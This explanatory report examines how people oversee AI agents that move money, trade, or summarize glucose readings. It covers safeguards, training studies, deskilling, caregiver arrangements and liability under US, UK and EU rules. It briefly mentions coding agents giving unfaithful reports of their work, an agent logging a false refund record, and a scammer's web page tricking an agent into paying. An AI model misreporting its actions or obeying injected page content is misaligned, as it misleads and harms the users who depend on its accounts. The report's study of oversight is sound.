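Alerts are easy to send, but each one makes users more likely to ignore the next. Sam could read eight trade notifications a month, but if an agent made hundreds of trades, the notification he needed to see would be hard to find. A phone can also silence an alert, as happened to some users of glucose monitors.

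Alerts also miss failures to act. If the agent never moves Ruth's $140, the bank has no transaction to report. She would need an alert when no money has reached her savings by payday evening, but banks more often report what did happen. A broker's alerts don't help with a conflict of interest either, because the broker is unlikely to tell Sam that its own product is a bad deal.

### Time to undo a mistake

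A bank could hold any transfer to a new recipient for 24 hours, so that Ruth could cancel a mistaken one before it did any harm. This would help most with single large errors. A similar hold would probably have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens, because Pash noticed the error the same day. The case for undo periods with AI agents rests on examples like this, since good trials are lacking.

A hold works only if the user notices the transfer in time. If Ruth checks once a fortnight and gets no alerts, she has about a one-in-14 chance of checking during a 24-hour hold. With an alert from the bank, she could learn of the transfer within minutes. Holds and independent alerts are therefore much more useful together.

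The drawback is delay, which matters little for savings but a lot for a concert ticket or an urgent bill. It also rules out some uses. Sam can cancel an order that the market hasn't filled yet, but he can't cancel a completed trade if the price falls. Nobody can take back a dose of insulin, although eating sugar can counteract it.

A card purchase can sometimes be undone by disputing the charge, though this is slower. OpenAI says ChatGPT Wallet preserves a card's existing protections for eligible disputes. These protections help if a shop charges the wrong amount or sends nothing, but Ruth may find it harder to dispute a cuff that she approved and that doesn't fit.

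### A second model as reviewer

A company can have another AI model check an agent's actions or reports, before or after the agent acts. The second model can read every line of a log that Ruth would never open. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a second model caught most of the unfaithful reports by coding agents, but it might do better or worse with bank transfers.

The two models may also make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Those models are old now, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but choosing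 a reviewer from a rival company isn't enough to make its errors independent of the first model's.

Suppose Ruth's agent gets one transfer in 100 wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors it is able to recognize. The effect of shared errors is large:

| | Errors that get through if the models share none | Errors that get through if they share half |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
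| One reviewer | 1 in 500 | 1 in 167 |
| Two reviewers | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 192 |

If half of the errors are invisible to every reviewer, a second reviewer adds almost nothing. Checking the log against different evidence would help more. A reviewer that reads only the agent's log will miss a false record of a refund, but a simple program with no language model can compare the log with the bank's list of transactions.

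Review takes computing time and produces false alarms. If it flagged 1% of harmless actions, Ruth would hardly notice, with only 26 transfers a year. But if Sam's agent used Robinhood's tools 200 times a day, he would get about two false alarms daily and would soon start approving flagged actions without reading them. The reviewer also can't account for facts that nobody gave it, such as last week's increase in Ruth's rent.

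### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to improve the user's judgment at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing, which means interrupting the habit of automatically accepting a suggestion. In the experiment, 199 people chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

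These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, though they may need the help least. A company competing for customers has a reason not to ship a feature that users dislike and that mainly helps a minority.

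More recent experiments have had mixed results. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic questions and estimation tasks. Participants answered alone, saw advice from a language model, and then answered again. The researchers tested three ways of presenting the advice to curb overreliance. Participants followed bad advice less often, but they generally got no better at telling bad advice from good. In some conditions, they became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model.

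In an experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether or not the answers were right. Providing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. The experiment tested question answering, but for money, its results suggest showing Ruth the bank's own record next to the agent's claim, since a paragraph of reasoning could make her more likely to accept a wrong claim.

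When Zhou and colleagues tested well-timed pauses for confirmation, about four in five participants preferred them to a single check at the end. Those pauses saved time, whereas Buçinca and colleagues' designs added time. Users seem more willing to accept interruptions that spare them from redoing work than interruptions whose only benefit is making them think harder.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add "strategic points of friction" and displays that help people recover their sense of what the agent is doing. The pauses have to be selective, because users would start clicking through them without checking if one came before every action. On payday, for example, Ruth's agent might ask how much she expects it to have saved before showing her the amount. That would take her perhaps 20 seconds, 26 times a year. Asking such questions wouldn't be practical for hundreds of trades, and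 it can't help if she doesn't know the right answer.

### Planted test errors

Airport baggage screeners face an extreme version of Ruth's problem, because almost every bag is harmless. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

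Airports try to counter this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener flags or misses it, then learns that it was a test. The tests give screeners something to find and let supervisors record who finds it. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that most of their attempts to fix the problem failed, but that people did better on rare targets after short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback. They improved because they became more willing to report a target, which also means more false alarms.

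A household offers far fewer chances to test vigilance with planted errors. A screener sees hundreds of bags in a shift, but Ruth has only 26 paydays a year. If her bank planted an error in one payday message out of ten, she would see two or three a year. Someone who catches only half of all errors has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three, so a perfect year would be weak evidence that Ruth checks carefully.

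Live tests could also do harm. If a message falsely reported that $410 had moved, Ruth might transfer money back before learning that it was a test. After a few tests, she might dismiss a real error as another test. A fake glucose reading would be far worse because the wearer could take insulin in response.

Practice away from the live account makes more sense. Twice a year, an app could show Ruth ten old payday messages, four of them containing errors, beside the matching bank statements and give her the answers straight away. This would take about five minutes and put no money at risk. It resembles the practice sessions that worked for Wolfe and colleagues, but nobody knows whether the benefit would last six months or carry over from X-ray images to bank statements.

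### Which safeguards work while the user sleeps?

| Safeguard | What it needs from the user | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account and caps | Setting them once | Losses within the cap, leveraged losses, missed payments |
| Permissions that expire | Renewing them | Errors before the expiry date |
| Automatic stops and fallback modes | Nothing at the time | Errors in the data that trigger the stop |
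| Second-model review | Nothing, unless it raises an alarm | Errors that both models make |
| Signed mandates | Careful reading before signing | Bad purchases within the terms |
| Approval of each trade | Attention every time | Mistakes that look reasonable |
| Independent alerts | Reading them and acting | Things that should have happened but didn't |
| Undo periods | Noticing before the deadline | Anything instant or irreversible |
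| Cognitive forcing | Effort at each decision | Errors the user can't recognize |
| Planted errors | Regular practice | Everything, unless the user's checks improve |

The safeguards in the first four rows work without the user's attention once they are in place. Mandates need some attention, because shops and banks can enforce them while Ruth is asleep, but only she can make sure the terms are right. The rest depend on attention and will weaken as it fades.

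Caps and expiry dates should come first, since they have minor drawbacks and work even if nobody detects the error. They limit the user's possible loss to a tolerable amount, which the other safeguards can then reduce. Ruth could let her agent move at most $200 per payday, only into her own savings account, with permission that expires after two paydays. If she forgets to renew it, the agent will stop saving for her, which is annoying but does her very little harm.

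## Can people learn to oversee an agent, and who cannot?

Caps and expiry dates limit what Ruth can lose, but someone still has to notice errors that stay within those limits. That takes a few nontechnical skills. Ruth needs them for her own accounts and, increasingly, for those of her mother, Jean, who is 78 and lives alone. Jean takes insulin for type 2 diabetes and wears a glucose sensor. She has started letting an agent pay her bills and summarize her overnight readings.

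### Four skills

A good instruction states a goal, its limits and when to stop. "Keep my savings topped up" leaves the agent to decide how much to move and when. Ruth could instead write: "On payday, move anything above $800 into savings, up to $200. If my pay is late or a bill has gone up, stop and tell me." The second sentence covers times when the first no longer suits her situation.

Overseers also need to know **what a normal result looks like**. Jean's blood sugar rises after breakfast and falls over the next few hours. If her sensor reading drops from 150 to 60 mg/dL in five minutes, the sensor is probably wrong, because blood sugar rarely moves that fast. She should do a fingerstick test, and treat the low as real if she can't test.

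**Spotting a missing item** is harder, because the user has to know what should be there. Jean's sensor records a reading every five minutes, so eight hours of sleep should produce 96. If the agent reports that "all 61 readings were in range", nearly three hours are missing. For bills, Jean can compare the agent's summary with a written list, because a summary can look fine even when the water bill is missing.

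Finally, somebody has to be able to take over by hand. Ruth should be able to log in to her bank and pay the rent herself. Jean needs test strips that haven't expired and her doctor's written instructions for dosing without the sensor. They could each practice every few months to catch problems, such as a forgotten password, before a failure.

### Meeting a failure works better than a warning

The best evidence that people can learn to check comes from experiments on older automation. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The researchers first taught the students to find faults without the aid and warned them all that it could fail. For half the students, it failed during practice, raising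 no alarm for two of ten faults.

In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in practice. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, so did 22% of the first group and 18% of the second. The first group had apparently learned more from one real failure than from the warning.

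But the lesson was narrow. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, about three-quarters of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe found the reverse. People who had seen wrong diagnoses during practice later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't check more when the aid was silent. So after a failed transfer, Ruth might watch transfers closely and still not notice a missing bill.

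Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), repeated the exercise with 88 students, whom they told to check every diagnosis. Half of them saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, 2 of those 44 followed another wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen only correct ones. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to check it, but most of those five apparently hadn't taken it in. Ruth could likewise open the app and close it without reading her balance, so she has good reason to write the number down when she checks.

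These results seem to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Yet *Check the box!* (2023) cites a flight-simulator study in which people did better after researchers told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. The simplest explanation is that training reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them. The spacecraft experiments tested young engineers within hours or days of training, so they can't show whether the effect would last until Ruth's fortieth payday.

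People react to the errors of newer AI systems too. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 577 people, in which an AI tool for drawing diagrams was set to fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. It is sensible to use a bad tool less, but someone with a mostly good agent needs to keep using it and check its work better.

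### What AI literacy lessons change

Schools and employers more often teach AI literacy, which covers how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them well. Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it reduces overreliance.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian high school students eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong. Some students first read a short text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. Those students accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small group. They also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19%. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without clearly making them better at telling right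 answers from wrong ones, although they felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely.

A longer lesson with practice did better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. Two days after the workshop, the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot and a suggested prompt for each problem. Half of the prompts left out important information. Workshop pupils accepted 52% of these poor prompts, compared with 67% for the others. When workshop pupils accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others.

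The school assigned whole classes by timetable instead of assigning pupils at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Clerc and colleagues also didn't test whether pupils checked facts against outside sources, as Ruth does with her bank statement.

Another approach is to teach people where a particular model tends to fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people this way, and 18 got better at predicting which questions an older model would get wrong. The participants were doctoral students and their friends. They saw the same questions before and after the training, and the study had no untrained comparison group. Participants also got worse in a few subjects, apparently because they applied the lessons to questions that didn't fit.

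An earlier study found that similar teaching did not improve the answers people gave with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can know the AI is probably wrong and still be unable to answer the question. Jean would be in this position if she distrusted a reading but had no test strips. Lessons about a model's weaknesses also go out of date when the company updates it.

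### More confident, but not more accurate

People who know more about AI can also be worse at judging how well they perform with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 logic questions with ChatGPT. On average, they got 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. Most users prompted ChatGPT only once per question, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which describes the published version of the research.

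The participants rated their own literacy, and someone who overrates their knowledge of AI may well overrate their test score too, so this finding doesn't show that learning about AI causes overconfidence. But it does mean that instructors shouldn't judge a course by asking people how much they learned. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played training a language model scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale, but not significantly higher on the scale's questions about recognizing AI persuasion and its influence.

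Knowing the subject seems to help more reliably. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when an AI mislabeled a tutoring question, experienced tutors got it wrong 66% of the time, compared with 76% for people recruited online. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that students who knew more about programming relied on the AI's advice more appropriately.

Wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead even experts. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

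No study here directly compared teaching people about AI with teaching them about the subject the agent handles. Still, if Ruth has one free evening, she would probably do better to learn her own bills and paydays than how a language model predicts words.

### What the school framework asks for

The OECD and the European Commission published the final version of their AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools in June 2026. The AILit Framework, as they call it, has 19 competences in four areas, and the area called Manage AI covers delegation. It asks learners to do four things, according to OECD / European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026):

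- decide whether a task suits AI at all
- choose a suitable kind of AI for it
- break the problem into parts, and decide which parts AI should do or help with
- monitor and evaluate the AI's work throughout

In one exercise, the teacher calls out everyday tasks and pupils walk to the corner of the room marked "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure", then defend their choice. In announcing the framework, Rowe (2026) stresses that learners should also be able to decide when not to use AI.

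This is a good start for anyone who will later delegate to an agent, but overseeing an agent with standing instructions takes more. In the framework's lesson on verifying AI output, pupils compare recommended restaurants with other sources before deciding whether a tourist would like them, but Ruth's agent has already moved the money by the time she looks. She has to remember to check without a teacher or a deadline, and keep checking after months of finding nothing wrong.

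Adults get less help. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act covers AI literacy for staff who work with AI systems, but the European think tank interface found no published evidence that any literacy program meets the article's requirements. A better way to test a course for people like Ruth would be to plant an error in a practice account three months after the course and see who finds it.

### Does the skill fade?

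Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they no longer practice. The best-known evidence on whether this happens with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. Doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI after that, and the researchers compared those from the first three months with colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall was still statistically significant after adjusting for differences such as the patients'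 age and sex.

A drop of six percentage points matters because a missed adenoma can become a cancer. All 19 doctors were experienced. The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, is the strongest reason so far to worry that routine AI use damages a professional skill.

But the study was observational, so other things may have changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload or the kinds of patients they saw. A comparison with similar centers that never adopted AI would have helped to rule this out. Three months is also very soon for experts to lose a skill. They may have kept it but looked less carefully because they were used to the AI's help.

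The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they caught its mistakes, so it is more relevant to Ruth's ability to do the agent's work herself than to her ability to spot a wrong transfer.

It is less clear what losing skill means for a layperson. Ruth used to do her own budget, though badly, so she has some skill to lose. A 19-year-old whose agent has handled every paycheck has almost none, and the danger is that they never learn. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who use agents for unfamiliar tasks may never develop the basic skills they would need to step in.

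Relying on an agent for a task you can't do yourself could be reasonable. Most drivers can't repair an engine, but they can call a mechanic. It is a bad choice only if the person has to take over and has nobody to call. A 19-year-old with a small bank balance and a patient parent can wait to learn until after the first failure. Someone who takes insulin can't safely wait that long, and should learn to test and dose by hand before relying on automation.

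### People who gain the most and can check the least

Training won't work for some people. Jean might benefit more from an agent than anyone else in the family, because she forgets bills and finds her glucose charts confusing. But the same problems make her less able to notice when the agent is wrong.

Money trouble can begin years before a dementia diagnosis. *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2021) linked credit records to the Medicare claims of more than 81,000 older Americans who lived alone. Six years before their diagnosis, people with dementia were already more likely to miss payments than similar people who were not diagnosed. Two and a half years before, they were also more likely to have a poor credit score.

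The early difference was very small, with 77 people in 1,000 missing payments compared with 73. Ruth can therefore infer almost nothing from one missed payment about whether her mother is developing dementia. The finding matters for oversight because some people's ability to manage money is already declining during years when they, their families and their banks assume they can check an agent's work.

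An agent could also hide the decline by paying every bill on time. Jean would avoid late fees, but her family would lose one of the signs that might have led them to ask how she was coping. Ruth could replace that sign by going through a statement with her mother every few months and asking what each payment is for.

People can also lose the ability to check temporarily. Low blood sugar can cause confusion, so Jean may be least able to judge her sensor's alarm when it matters most. A fever, a new medicine or a week in the hospital can have a similar effect on someone who normally checks well.

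### Sharing the job with a relative

If Jean can't check reliably, another person can do some of it for her. The usual arrangements differ in how much they reveal and how much power they give away:

| Arrangement | What the helper sees | What the helper can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted contact at a broker | Only what the broker shares when it is worried | Talk to the broker, but not trade | The broker may not notice the problem |
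| View-only access to a bank account | Every transaction | Raise the alarm | Loss of privacy |
| Remote follower of a glucose sensor | Readings and alerts, almost live | Phone Jean or send help | Lost sleep for one, a feeling of being watched for the other |
| Power of attorney over money | Usually everything | Move money | The helper can steal or make mistakes too |

Adding a second person doesn't necessarily catch more errors. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. If Ruth and her mother read the same agent's summary, they will probably both believe it, so Ruth should look at the bank's own record instead. The same paper cites evidence that people show less automation bias when they are responsible for the accuracy of their decisions. Making one person responsible for each check would therefore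 help, especially if Ruth and her brother both follow Jean's sensor and each might assume the other heard the alarm.

Remote following can also fail without the follower noticing. Over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2019, a server failure kept Dexcom glucose readings from reaching followers' phones. The wearers' own alarms still worked, but a parent who assumed that no alert meant normal glucose was receiving no readings. Ruth needs an alert for missing data as well as for low readings, and her mother still needs an alarm that can wake her.

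Following every reading would wear Ruth out, as it did the caregivers in Altnickel's report, and reveal more than she needs to know. She could ask for an immediate alert when the reading is dangerously low, and for a milder low only if it lasts 20 minutes. Bank alerts for unpaid bills, new recipients and payments above $300 would catch most serious errors without showing her what her mother spends on wine or gives to her church.

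Jean may not want even that. She has a right to make purchases that Ruth thinks are foolish, and if Ruth questions each one, she is checking her mother rather than the agent. Shared access can also help a relative steal, so it may be wise for one person to have authority to move money and another to read the statements.

Jean and Ruth would do best to agree on this while Jean can still decide. They could write down who sees what, what would justify giving Ruth more control, and how Jean can withdraw access. They should review the agreement twice a year, and Ruth can use those reviews to ask Jean to explain what the agent is supposed to do. If Jean no longer can, Ruth should help her switch to a simpler arrangement, with fixed automatic payments from the bank for regular bills and a monthly check by Ruth. Jean's doctor may also be able to simplify her insulin regimen.

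## Who bears the loss, and what do regulators require?

Checks and limits reduce losses, but someone still has to bear those that remain. Suppose Ruth lets her agent pay her $900 rent from her bank account. One month it picks the wrong name from her saved payees and sends the money to a plumber who fixed her boiler two years ago. The plumber ought to return it but doesn't answer her messages. Ruth can then try to recover the money from her bank or the company that makes the agent.

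### One wrong payment under US law

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects people whose money leaves a bank account electronically, and Regulation E sets out the details. If a transfer is unauthorized, the bank usually has to bear most or all of the loss. Under the definition quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. Ruth seems to have a good case, since she never agreed to pay the plumber and got nothing for her $900.

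However, an exception in the definition probably rules out her claim. A transfer isn't unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it an "access device", meaning a card, a code or some other way into the account. The official commentary in the Code of Federal Regulations (*12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*) gives the example of a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed. The customer is "fully liable" for those transfers until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make them.

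The law firm Goodwin applies the same reasoning to AI in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). It says that if a consumer hands over credentials so that an agent can pay, the law presumes the payment is authorized, even when the agent does something the consumer never intended. The firm considers the law largely settled for disputes between users and their banks.

The wording still leaves some room for argument, because the commentary's examples are people. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organization (eCFR, the government's online edition), and software is neither. A bank could argue that Ruth made the payment herself, using the agent as a tool. It could also argue that she gave access to the company behind the agent, which is an organization, and she would bear the loss under either argument.

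Ruth might do better by calling the payment an error. Regulation E makes banks correct several kinds of error, including an "incorrect" transfer. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly take on the job of paying for agents' mistakes. Her bank would reply that it sent exactly what it was told to send. The Consumer Bankers Association, the banks' trade group, concluded after a symposium that it is unclear how the existing protections apply to payments by agents (CBA).

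| What happened | Likely result under Regulation E | How settled is it? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals Ruth's login and takes money | The bank bears most or all of it | Settled |
| The bank sends a different amount from the one ordered | The bank corrects it | Settled |
| The agent pays the wrong person | Ruth bears it | Settled for human helpers, less so for software |
| The agent pays after Ruth has told the bank it no longer may | The bank bears it | Settled for human helpers, less so for software |
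| A scammer's web page tricks the agent into paying | Unclear, since the scammer never held her login | Untested |

When Ruth stops using an agent, the fourth row is a reason for her to notify her bank in writing as well as disconnect the agent.

Her claim against the agent's maker is much harder to predict, and Goodwin says this is "where the real risk lives". The outcome would depend on the terms she accepted when she signed up, and on general law about negligence and misleading statements. If the agent had bought the wrong item, the sale might still bind her. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no human reviewed what it did.

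A separate law covers credit cards. It caps a customer's liability for unauthorized use at $50 and lets customers dispute charges for goods that never arrived. But the cap also depends on whether whoever used the card had authority, so giving an agent the card raises the same problem. Visa added duties for agent platforms to its rules on 24 October 2026 but did not add separate rules for disputes, according to Chargeflow, which sells dispute software.

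### The deadline runs whether or not she looks

Even when the bank is responsible, the customer has to report the problem in time. If Ruth loses her debit card and tells the bank within two business days of finding out, she can lose at most $50. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500. She also has 60 days from the day the bank sends a statement to report any unauthorized transfer on it. If she misses that deadline, she can lose everything a thief takes between the deadline and her report, if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented the loss. The bank can hold her liable only if it has already told her about her liability and whom to contact, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains.

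Suppose a thief gets Ruth's account number, without her card or code, and takes $100 a week. If she checks her statement every fortnight and reports the theft, she gets all the money back. If she first looks 180 days after the bank sent the statement, she bears the losses from the last 120 days, which is about 17 withdrawals, or $1,700.

The 60 days start when the bank sends the statement, even if Ruth never opens it. If her agent reads it for her and reports nothing unusual, the deadline stays the same.

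British and European customers get more time. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations, a customer must report an unauthorized payment without undue delay after noticing it, and no later than 13 months after the money left. If a thief used a lost or stolen card, the customer normally loses at most £35. The EU has the same 13-month limit and a €50 cap. But these rules also depend on consent, so a British bank could argue that the customer had consented to the agent's payment in advance. British banks must refund many customers whom criminals tricked into making a payment, but that scheme wouldn't cover a software error.

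The EU may go further. Chargeflow reports that the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, has an article on consumer contracts that AI agents make. It would require control settings for consumers and disclosure of conflicts of interest, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states still have to consider the proposal.

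### Is the broker giving advice?

Sam has less protection for his $3,000, because no rule entitles an investor to a refund when a broker correctly carries out a bad order. American brokers must act in a customer's best interest when they recommend a trade, but Robinhood says that hosting a customer's agent is not financial advice. If that is right, Robinhood didn't recommend the trade and the duty doesn't apply.

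Seven Democratic members of Congress questioned this arrangement in a letter to the SEC dated 23 June 2026. Foster and Sherman (2026), the first two signatories, note that brokers' disclosures disclaim any control, supervision, monitoring or auditing of the agents. They put 13 questions to the SEC and asked for answers by 31 July. The main ones for someone like Sam are:

- whether using an outside agent reduces any of the broker's duties to the customer
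- what liability an AI developer has when its agent trades for someone
- when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or investment adviser
- whether the SEC has required or recommended safeguards such as order limits, trade approval, transaction logs and a way to dispute trades
- whether agents trained on similar data could all buy or sell at once

The letter also urges the SEC to revisit the issues in a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' predictive software. The SEC withdrew that proposal in 2025.

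In a speech in May, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, according to the blog elmerdata.ai. The blog points out that this settles responsibility only in the easy case, where the broker builds the agent itself. It also reports that Atkins's July statement on the SEC's regulatory agenda announced no rule on trading by agents. The SEC could act against the robo-advisers because they ran the software and had misdescribed it, but a broker that disclaims all knowledge of an agent makes fewer claims about it that could prove false.

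FINRA, which oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision, warned firms in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority and make decisions that are hard to trace. The warning is about agents that brokers use in their own business, so it doesn't establish who pays when a customer's agent makes a mistake.

Meanwhile, the number of people affected has grown quickly. Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, according to The Information, and that number had more than doubled by late September.

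### The Mills Review

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), commissioned the fullest official study of what happens when consumers delegate their finances. It asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to look at how AI could change personal finance by 2030. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) draws on 140 written submissions, eight focus groups and a survey of 5,026 adults with bank accounts.

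Mills describes five roles for the human as AI does more of the work. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. A consultant receives its recommendations and decides, an approver authorizes what it has prepared, and an observer watches the results while it acts within set limits. Ruth was an approver when she bought the cuff and became an observer when she set up her payday transfer.

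Mills thinks existing rules work well for the first three roles but less well for the last two. A person who consents once may not understand the thousands of small decisions that follow, and may suffer losses before noticing a problem. Approvers and observers are also less likely to notice when a company treats them badly, because they see less of what happens. Some may lose the ability to question the agent or manage without it.

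But Mills also sees large benefits, particularly for people who are short of time or confidence. British savers keep about £300 billion in accounts that pay little interest, and only 9% of adults get financial advice in a year. An agent that moved savings to a better account could help people who would never get round to doing it themselves.

The research company Yonder ran the survey online in April 2026 and asked people how likely they would be to use three kinds of AI for their finances. Of those surveyed, 36% said they would definitely or probably use AI that makes recommendations, compared with 30% for AI that acts but asks permission each time and 20% for AI that acts by itself on instructions set in advance. The FCA equates that 20% to 11 million adults (FCA). Among people who already used AI, 28% said they would definitely or probably use AI that acts by itself.

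Mills also divided people by how confident they were with AI and how aware they were of its limits:

| Group | Share of adults | Confident using AI? | Aware of its limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 43% | No | Yes |
| Cautious | 31% | Yes | Yes |
| Optimists | 19% | Yes | Less so |
| Overreliant | 7% | No | Less so |

The last two groups make up about a quarter of adults, and Mills says people who accept AI's output uncritically are more open to letting it act on its own. If so, the first people to delegate may be those least inclined to check. However, the groups are based on what people said about AI, and nobody measured whether they caught its mistakes.

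The survey also found that only 40% of people knew they would have no formal route to compensation if something went wrong after they took financial advice from a general-purpose AI service. The rest didn't know or believed that protections existed. One focus group member asked about losses caused by an agent: "am I protected or is it, kind of, you signed this secret waiver?" Clear protection if things went wrong was the most common answer when people were asked what would make them more willing to use AI, though only 32% chose it.

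Mills doesn't propose a rule for who should pay, but suggests who might be liable under different arrangements:

| Who provides the agent | Who might be liable |
|---|---|
| The phone's operating system | Mainly the financial company, perhaps with the phone platform |
| A general AI app | The financial company, and the AI company for its part as go-between |
| A bank's own app | The bank |
| A comparison service | The service for choosing the provider, and the provider for carrying out the transaction |
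| The customer, who brings their own agent | The customer for the agent's choice of provider, and the provider for carrying out the transaction |

Sam's agent at Robinhood is closest to the last row, in which the customer carries the most risk. Mills also thinks an independent agent could serve customers best, because a bank's agent has less reason to send them to a competitor. A customer could therefore give up protection to get an agent with fewer conflicts of interest.

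Mills made seven recommendations to the FCA:

1. Review which AI services fall under financial regulation, within three to six months.
2. Coordinate better with other regulators, at home and abroad.
3. Track how much autonomy AI is gaining, and clarify how existing duties apply to it.
4. Expand the FCA's AI Lab so that it can assess new models.
5. Lay the foundations for agents to operate in finance.
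6. Use AI in the FCA's own supervision, with humans still making the decisions.
7. Develop a public-interest AI service that helps people manage money.

The fifth would affect someone like Ruth most. An agent would need a verifiable identity and a mandate stating what it may do, up to what limit, and how the customer can cancel it. Firms would have to keep evidence of what the agent did. Mills prefers to develop these standards as part of open finance, the FCA's plan to let people share their financial data between companies. The main drawback is delay, because agents may spread faster than open finance.

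The first recommendation also matters for compensation, because customers of authorized firms can usually take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, while users of an unregulated chatbot can't. Mills recommended this review but left the decision to the FCA's board and executives, although A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says that the FCA will carry it out within three to six months.

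### What British regulators have done since

In October 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), with examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and from firms testing AI with it. On 24 November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations aimed at technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

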